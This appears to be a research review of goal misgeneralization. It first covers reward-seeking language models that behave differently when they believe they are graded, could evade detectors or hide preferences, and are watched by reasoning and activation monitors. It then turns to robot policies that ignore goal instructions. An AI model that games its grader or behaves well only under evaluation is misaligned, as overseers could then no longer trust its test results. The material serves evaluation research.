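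This agreement is unsurprising, because the equation is true by the definitions of an average and of $\omega_t$. The experiments mainly show that a moderate number of samples is enough to estimate its terms. Calculating $\omega_t$ also requires the updated model, and Soubki and colleagues accept that the equation accounts for past changes and doesn't forecast a training run. Developers can use it to detect that a trait is spreading because of its association with reinforced answers, early enough to act.

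They suggest subtracting a penalty $\lambda s$ from the reward when a bad trait spreads. Penalizing reward-seeking this way is difficult because the detector that the penalty needs becomes part of the grader. A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader could learn to avoid detection instead of losing the trait.

### Why varied training can help and harm

Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research address the causes more directly in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One such pressure may come from variety in the training tasks. *Physics of RL*, which uses a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

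A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model makes 10,000 successful attempts, spread evenly over different kinds of task. In 1% of them it succeeds by reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward, and in the rest it uses a habit that suits only that kind of task. With 10 kinds of task, each habit produces 990 successes and reward-seeking produces 100. With 1,000 kinds, each habit produces about 10 and reward-seeking still produces 100. If every success strengthens the strategy behind it, and reward-seeking carries over from one kind of task to another, reward-seeking gains more than any single habit once there are more than 99 kinds.

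In this example, halving the initial share of reward-seeking roughly doubles the number of kinds of task it needs. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough extra task variety can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out rarer. If the initial share and the variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where reward-seeking becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line.

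This result is compatible with CoinRun, where variety made agents pursue the right thing, although the two seem to conflict. Variety removes aims that stop earning reward when conditions change, such as "run to the right" and many narrow habits of language models. But "do what the grader rewards" keeps earning reward on every task as long as the model judges the grader correctly. Variety can therefore remove one kind of wrong aim while making another more likely.

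But variety may also benefit the intended aim, because a model that tries to work out what its user wants can apply that strategy to every kind of task. Variety alone therefore doesn't favour reward-seeking over helpfulness, but grading mistakes do. If the grader rewards the wrong thing on 2% of tasks, those tasks favour the reward-seeker over the helpful model, just as moving the coin 2% of the time favoured the agent that went for the coin. Designers who add varied tasks therefore also need accurate graders for them, and accurate grading becomes harder as the number of tasks grows.

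The o3 experiment doesn't test this hypothesis, because its checkpoints differed in how much training they had received and the researchers didn't vary the range of tasks separately. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with the same amount of computation, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and then measure reward-seeking in each.

### Evaluating an agent that responds to grading

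Testers can easily improve the evaluation of a CoinRun agent by moving the coin and seeing where the agent goes. A reward-seeking model is harder to evaluate because the test may look like it is being graded, and the model may behave well for that reason.

The figures from the promise task show how misleading this could be. Suppose the late checkpoint's two rates carried over to other situations, and that the model believes honesty is being graded in 95% of safety tests but only 20% of everyday tasks. It would break its promises at these rates:

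$$\text{in tests: } 0.95 \times 9\% + 0.05 \times 87\% \approx 13\%, \qquad \text{in use: } 0.20 \times 9\% + 0.80 \times 87\% \approx 71\%$$

More tests of the same kind would only measure the 13% more precisely. Evaluators would need to vary what the model believes about the grading while keeping the task the same, as Højmark and colleagues did. They would also need access to the model's weights or a finetuning service, which outside testers often lack.

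Reading a model's reasoning can help reveal reward-seeking, but it misses some cases. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. The researchers also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

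Documents that change a model's beliefs may also stop working, because Højmark and colleagues worry that more capable models could notice the change and hide their real preferences. For now, they suggest repeating the measurement throughout training, since a sudden rise in the grader's influence relative to the developers' could be an early sign that the grader is rewarding something unintended.

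Reward-seeking also complicates the usual remedy for a failed evaluation, training the model against the bad behaviour. A model that broke promises because it expected the grader to reward finished tasks might learn only that this grader rewards keeping promises. It would then pass the evaluation but could still break promises wherever it expected a different grader or none. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support from earlier work by several of the same researchers, in which training against scheming carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

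## Tests of whether a goal input steers a trained agent

The CoinRun agents had no input for telling them to go to the coin, but even an agent with a goal input may not use it. A trained agent can receive a new goal and still skilfully do whatever it usually does in that place. People then lose the main control that a goal is supposed to give them, which is the ability to redirect the agent without retraining it. An ordinary success rate can hide this problem, because an agent that ignores its goal still succeeds whenever someone asks for the usual task.

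### When the scene gives away the goal

Suppose a robot arm learns by copying demonstrations. Every scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction to open the cabinet, and every scene with a bottle comes with the instruction to pick up the bottle. An arm that uses only the scene can copy every demonstration, so it gains nothing by also using the instruction.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a limit on information. Let $s$ be the scene, $g$ the goal and $a$ the demonstrated movement. The entropy $H(g \mid s)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain someone would be about the goal after seeing only the scene. Watching the movement as well reduces this uncertainty to $H(g \mid a, s)$. The difference is the information that the goal and the movement share beyond what the scene reveals:

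$$I(g; a \mid s) = H(g \mid s) - H(g \mid a, s) \le H(g \mid s)$$

The inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty can't be negative. Mutual information is symmetric, so the information the goal adds about the movement can't exceed the uncertainty about the goal given the scene.

If each scene comes with one task, that uncertainty is zero and the goal adds nothing. Now suppose the arm faces a block and four bins, and the demonstrators use each bin equally often. Then

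$$H(g \mid s) = -4 \times \tfrac14 \log_2 \tfrac14 = 2 \text{ bits}.$$

If the demonstrators use four bins equally often and each movement shows which bin was the goal, the goal adds the full 2 bits of information. An arm that ignores the goal will choose the right bin only a quarter of the time. The goal adds much less if the demonstrators favor one bin, even with all four in view. If they use the red bin 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the uncertainty is only 0.24 bits, and an arm that always uses the red bin is right 97% of the time.

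Lian and colleagues conclude that near-zero uncertainty prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction, which is a stronger claim than the inequality proves. When each scene has only one task, an arm that relies on the scene and one that relies on the instruction can fit the training data equally well. Similarly, an agent that sought the coin and one that sought the end of the level could do equally well on CoinRun's training levels.

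The same argument applies when a program computes a reward from the goal. If each scene has only one goal, a policy that ignores the goal input can earn the same return as one that uses it. The Fetch tasks of Plappert and colleagues avoid this by drawing a new target position for each episode, and the agent can't infer that position from its other observations.

### Robots that take their goals in words

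Most tests of ignored goals use vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually start with a network that already relates images to text and train it to produce movements. As Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, describe, the usual training objective is to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible:

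$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s, g)\big]$$

These models are trained by imitation, with no reward and no practice by the robot itself. Tests of them can show whether a goal input steers a policy, but not whether a goal or a reward is the better training signal. A robot that practised its tasks and received no reward for picking up the wrong object might learn to use its instructions more.

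One experiment suggests that adding a reward isn't enough to make an agent follow its goal input. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained an imitation-based model further with PPO, rewarding success on the original instructions and scenes. The model's success rates in scenes with swapped objects and on changed tasks stayed within 4 percentage points of their earlier values. The extra training used the same pairs of scenes and instructions as before, so it added little training signal for telling the two apart. The result comes from one fairly short training run.

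Robot recordings are especially likely to make instructions redundant. Xu and colleagues point out that a demonstration contains many camera frames and movements but only one instruction. *Language2Drive* (2026) suggests a similar explanation for driving models that fail to follow instructions. If each traffic scene comes with only one expert route, a model can copy the route without working out what the instruction asks for.

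### Training without instructions

Lian and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter by training a model on camera images alone. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulator of household work, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that also received instructions.

They repeated the test on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks in four groups:

| LIBERO group | With instructions | Images only |
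| --- | --- | --- |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Object, Spatial and Long groups, each scene has one task. The Goal group has ten tasks in the same scene, so an arm that picks a task without using the instruction should succeed about 10% of the time. The actual success rate was almost exactly that.

Larger and more varied collections of recordings give a less clear result. On two of them, the training error was 0.13 with images only and 0.08 with instructions. The error without instructions is over 60% higher, which suggests that the instructions carried useful information, although Lian and colleagues call the two figures comparable. When the researchers moved the models to an unfamiliar simulator, the one without instructions hardly ever succeeded.

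These experiments show that a model often doesn't need instructions, but not that a model ignores the instructions it receives. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the instructions given to a trained model.

### Nonsense instructions and new targets

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (*LIBERO-PRO*, 2025) gave a robot arm strings such as "xxx" in place of an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket. The arm made almost the same movements as before. When they removed the salad dressing bottle, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup there instead, it picked up the soup.

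These were individual demonstrations, with no count of how often each behaviour occurred. Chen and colleagues also found a fault in the benchmark's released code. It took the instruction from a file name, so models received the original wording even in tests meant to rephrase the instruction or change the task. A model could therefore appear to ignore new instructions that it had never received. This makes the benchmark's original scores for changed instructions unreliable, though Chen and colleagues don't report that the fault affected the nonsense test.

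Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, measured the effect of meaningless instructions more systematically. One model they tested was $\pi_{0.5}$, from the company Physical Intelligence. When they replaced its instruction with an unrelated sentence, its rate of completing the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on the Object tasks and from 98.0% to 11.7% on the Goal tasks. The instruction therefore affects the model, but on the Object tasks the model still usually completed the original task without being told to.

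An effect on performance isn't the same as control over the goal. To test control, Jiang and colleagues kept the scene fixed and asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. They tested two vision-language-action models and two world-action models, which also learn to predict video. They then recorded which object each arm tried to pick up:

| Model | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object |
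| --- | --- | --- |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |

On physical robots, $\pi_{0.5}$ went for the requested object 10.8% of the time, and GR00T N1.7 did so 4.2% of the time. These models had high success rates on the original tasks, so poor motor skills can't explain the result.

A simple classifier could identify the requested object almost perfectly from internal signals in the part of each network that processes the instruction. This shows that the networks had not lost the object's name, but it is weaker evidence of understanding than it sounds, because the name is easy to find in that part of the network.

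### Going where the object used to be

A robot arm that fails to follow a new instruction may still be using the words in it. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, five models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

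Zhang and colleagues tested how the arms chose where to go by asking for a different object in a familiar scene. An arm repeating the scene's usual task would go to the usual target's place, an arm that had memorised a place for each object's name would go where the requested object had been in that object's training scenes, and an arm that looked for the object would go to its current position.

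OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA followed the scene rather than the instruction. The instruction did redirect the related models $\pi_0$, $\pi_0$-FAST and $\pi_{0.5}$, but to the wrong place: they went to where the requested object used to be, though $\pi_{0.5}$ did so only in most attempts.

The information bound also helps explain this behaviour if we exchange the goal and the scene:

$$I(s; a \mid g) \le H(s \mid g)$$

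If the butter is always in the same place during training, a robot told to fetch it can learn to go to that place without looking for the butter.

The results for $\pi_{0.5}$ seem to conflict, because in the tests by Jiang and colleagues it mostly picked up the scene's original target. Perhaps the original target sometimes stood where the newly requested object had been in training. An arm going to a memorised place would then pick up the original target, and a record of which object it chose wouldn't show why.

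Zhang and colleagues also studied two routes inside $\pi_{0.5}$ by which the instruction affects the arm's movement. In one, the object's name helps locate the object in the image, and the image then guides the arm. In the other, the instruction affects the movement directly. Under a stricter count that excluded ambiguous cases, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

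The model could locate the object, but the direct effect of the instruction often pulled the arm back to the object's old place. Without this direct effect, the model still reached the target in 199 of 200 attempts when the objects were in their usual places. The conflict did not show up in normal tests because the object's location and the direct effect of the instruction both led the arm to the same place.

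Chen and colleagues found that instructions can also select a whole sequence of movements from training. They made 381 attempts with $\pi_{0.5}$ after changing the instruction or the scene, and labelled what the arm did:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Followed the change, at least approximately | 27% |
| Repeated the original task | 52% |
| Did another task from training, or combined parts of familiar tasks | 17% |
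| Made no coherent movement | 4% |

Excluding the tests in which the old behaviour was still correct, the arm repeated familiar behaviour in 87% of attempts. When the researchers changed several parts of an instruction at once, the new words led the arm to do another task from its training, instead of the one requested, in 21 of 30 attempts.

The arm also kept using its camera after choosing the wrong object. In nine attempts, the researchers put another object in the target's usual place and shifted it by 10 cm. Each time, the arm adjusted for the shift and picked up that object, although the instruction named the target. Smooth, accurate movement is therefore poor evidence that a robot has understood its goal.

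*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) reports that current models also consistently have trouble using language to adjust how they do a task. It suggests that training may teach models to treat an instruction mainly as a label for a task. If so, a robot could respond to "put the block in the bin gently" exactly as it would without the word "gently".

### Goals that nobody can name

Reinforcement learning, like imitation, can leave the choice of goal outside people's control. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied reinforcement-learning agents in a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often couldn't explain the agents' choices.

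Dorn and colleagues propose that subtle features of the environment determined which goal an agent pursued, and call this implicit goal conditioning. Suppose a robot arm has an input for choosing the bin but none for choosing the block. If it takes the left-hand block in bright light and the right-hand block in shade, the lighting is in effect a goal input. A user wouldn't know to set it, and might conclude from tests in a bright laboratory that the arm always takes the left-hand block.

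*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) simplified the maze experiment in which Langosco and colleagues made agents choose between a familiar colour and a familiar shape. Changing only the random seed used in training could switch an agent's preference from colour to shape. The paper traced this to which colour channel of the image the agent happened to use to detect its target. An evaluator therefore can't assume that two agents trained on the same tasks will choose the same way.

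These studies concern goals that the user had no way to specify, so they don't measure how often reinforcement-learning agents ignore an explicit goal. They do show that when an agent has an input for only some goals, chance or accidental features of the environment determine its other choices.

### Training data that make the goal matter

Based on the information bounds, one possible remedy is to collect examples in which the same scene has different goals and examples in which the same goal requires different movements. Chen and colleagues tested the second kind. They mirrored or shifted simulated scenes, altered the recorded movements to match, and kept the versions that still completed the task. During training, they paired each original demonstration with its altered version under the same instruction.

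In a controlled comparison with $\pi_{0.5}$, this raised the average success rate from 36% to 59% with swapped objects, but only from 21% to 28% on tasks with changed instructions. The smaller gain makes sense because the new data varied object positions but didn't add new instructions.

The researchers also tested the idea on a physical robot arm, using 400 demonstrations in each condition. When all 400 used the same layout, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with objects in new positions. With 100 demonstrations in each of four layouts, it succeeded in 30 of 40, and pairing the demonstrations during training raised this to 35. Since the number of demonstrations was the same, the gain came from their variety and from the pairing. In simulation, training on all of the original demonstrations instead of a quarter of them didn't close the performance gap between familiar and changed tasks.

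The improvement also depended on which words had varied in training. When the researchers asked for a new destination in the Spatial tasks, the original model still completed the old placement in 29 of 30 attempts, and the retrained model did so in only 3. But when they asked for a different object, both models usually picked up the same bowl. Every Spatial training instruction had named that bowl, so nothing had taught the models to use the object's name.

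The scenes must also look different enough for the robot to select the correct movement. In an early version, the researchers mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the movement required but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on ordinary Object tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

Another approach trains the network to identify the object that an instruction names. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) did this with a world-action model, using examples in which the instruction asked for something other than the usual target. During training, a small extra layer had to pick out the requested object, and the researchers removed this layer before using the robot. Success at following instructions rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. The extra task strengthened a signal that was already in the network but had been too weak to override the usual behaviour.

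### Changing how much the instruction counts

New demonstrations are expensive, so researchers have also tried to get more use out of existing ones. Lian and colleagues added a term to the training objective that favours actions from which the instruction is easier to guess:

$$\log p(g \mid a, s) - \log p(g \mid s)$$

Suppose someone who sees only the scene gives the blue bin a 25% probability, and someone who also sees the movement gives it 100%. The term is then $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the scene had already made the blue bin certain, the term would be zero. The term's average is the same information that the bound limits, so in principle this method can't help much when every scene has one task.

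On four tasks in an unfamiliar simulator, the change raised the average success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%. Better grasping could account for some of that gain, because the success rate doesn't separate choosing the right object from handling it well.

Zhang and colleagues tested a correction that needs no training. Their program calculates how each of the two routes in $\pi_{0.5}$ affects the next movement, then strengthens the effect of the route through the image and subtracts the direct effect of the instruction. When the target had moved, the arm reached it in 52.6% of attempts, up from 22.0% without the correction, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. Performance in familiar scenes stayed about the same. The method requires access to the network's internals.

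In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from using irrelevant visual cues. They trained robots on two tasks, each with its own cue, such as a different camera angle or background. They then swapped the cues in the test, so the instruction indicated one task while the cue was the one previously paired with the other.

Task scrubbing adds a classifier that predicts the task from the image signals inside the network. Training improves the classifier while also changing the image signals to make it fail. Because the image signals keep changing, the instruction is a more consistent indicator of the task while the policy is learning. A new classifier could still identify the task from the image signals after training, so the method doesn't erase the cue.

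The table shows results for three models trained with different camera angles and for a variant of SmolVLA on a physical robot with different cup colours and backgrounds. Each cell gives the rate without scrubbing, then with it.

| Model | Followed the instruction and succeeded, cues exchanged | Attempted the task matching the cue | Succeeded with the usual cues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
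| $\pi_0$ | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| SmolVLA variant, physical robot | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |

Before scrubbing, SmolVLA never followed the cue, while $\pi_0$, trained on the same data, almost always did. This supports the weaker reading of the information bound, that a model can ignore redundant instructions but doesn't have to. SmolVLA still failed most of the exchanged-cue tests, but in other ways.

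The method isn't reliable for every model. One of the three training runs of $\pi_{0.5}$ still followed the cue about 90% of the time, and the model got worse at its ordinary tasks. Gerigk and colleagues also chose the strength of scrubbing for each model based partly on success with exchanged cues, so the method may do somewhat worse on a new task where no such test is available.

All their experiments used only two tasks at a time. In one experiment, the arm had to put a cube on a blue mat to the left or a red mat to the right. An arm that had learned "blue means left" would succeed without looking for the blue mat, so success doesn't rule out the memorised places that Zhang and colleagues found.

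### Checks for a goal-following agent

An evaluator can distinguish these failures by changing the goal and the scene separately. The table shows what to expect from three kinds of agent.

| Check | Ignores the goal | Memorised a place for each goal | Finds what the goal names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same scene, new goal | does the usual task | goes to the new object's old place | goes to the new object |
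| Same goal, object moved | goes to the old place | goes to the old place | goes to the object |
| Object absent | reaches for the old place | reaches for the old place | has nothing to reach for |
| Nonsense goal | does the usual task | may do any familiar task | has no task to do |

The most direct check is to ask for a new goal in the same scene. The new object should be visible, within reach and familiar from training, so that a failure can't come from poor motor skills or an unknown word. It should also be away from its training position. Otherwise, an agent that has memorised places will pass. To confirm that their changed tasks were possible, Chen and colleagues wrote a simple program that had access to every object's position. It succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts on a group of tasks where $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 11% of the time.

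The result also needs a baseline. If a scene has six objects and the evaluator asks for each equally often, an agent that always takes the same one will be right 17% of the time.

Recording where the agent goes, as well as whether it succeeds, helps show whether the goal input steers it. Suppose an evaluator asks a robot arm for the red, blue, green and yellow bins equally often. If the arm chooses the right bin 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time, its choices reveal about 0.64 of the 2 bits in the instruction. If it always swaps red with blue and green with yellow, it never succeeds, but its choices reveal all 2 bits. The goal input steers that arm completely, so relabelling the bins would fix it. If the arm always chooses red, its choices reveal 0 bits, and no change to the instruction will help.

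Tests that name an absent object or give a nonsense goal are harder to interpret. A robot trained only on sensible requests has seen no examples of refusing or stopping, so it may do something arbitrary even if goals normally steer its behavior. The tests are still worth running, because a robot that acts on a garbled command could do damage. If the designers want it to stop, they probably need to train it on examples of stopping.

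The reverse check is to keep the instruction and change the image. *LA4VLA* (2026) uses short commands, such as "move the object to the left", and removes the image or replaces it with one that doesn't match or that conflicts with the command. The correct direction is known in advance, so the evaluator can measure whether the movement follows the words or the picture.

Before any of these tests, the evaluator should log the exact goal that reaches the network, which would have exposed the fault in the LIBERO-PRO code. For goals given as coordinates, a program can then run the main check automatically by resetting the simulator to the same state, changing only the target, and measuring how much the block's final position changes.
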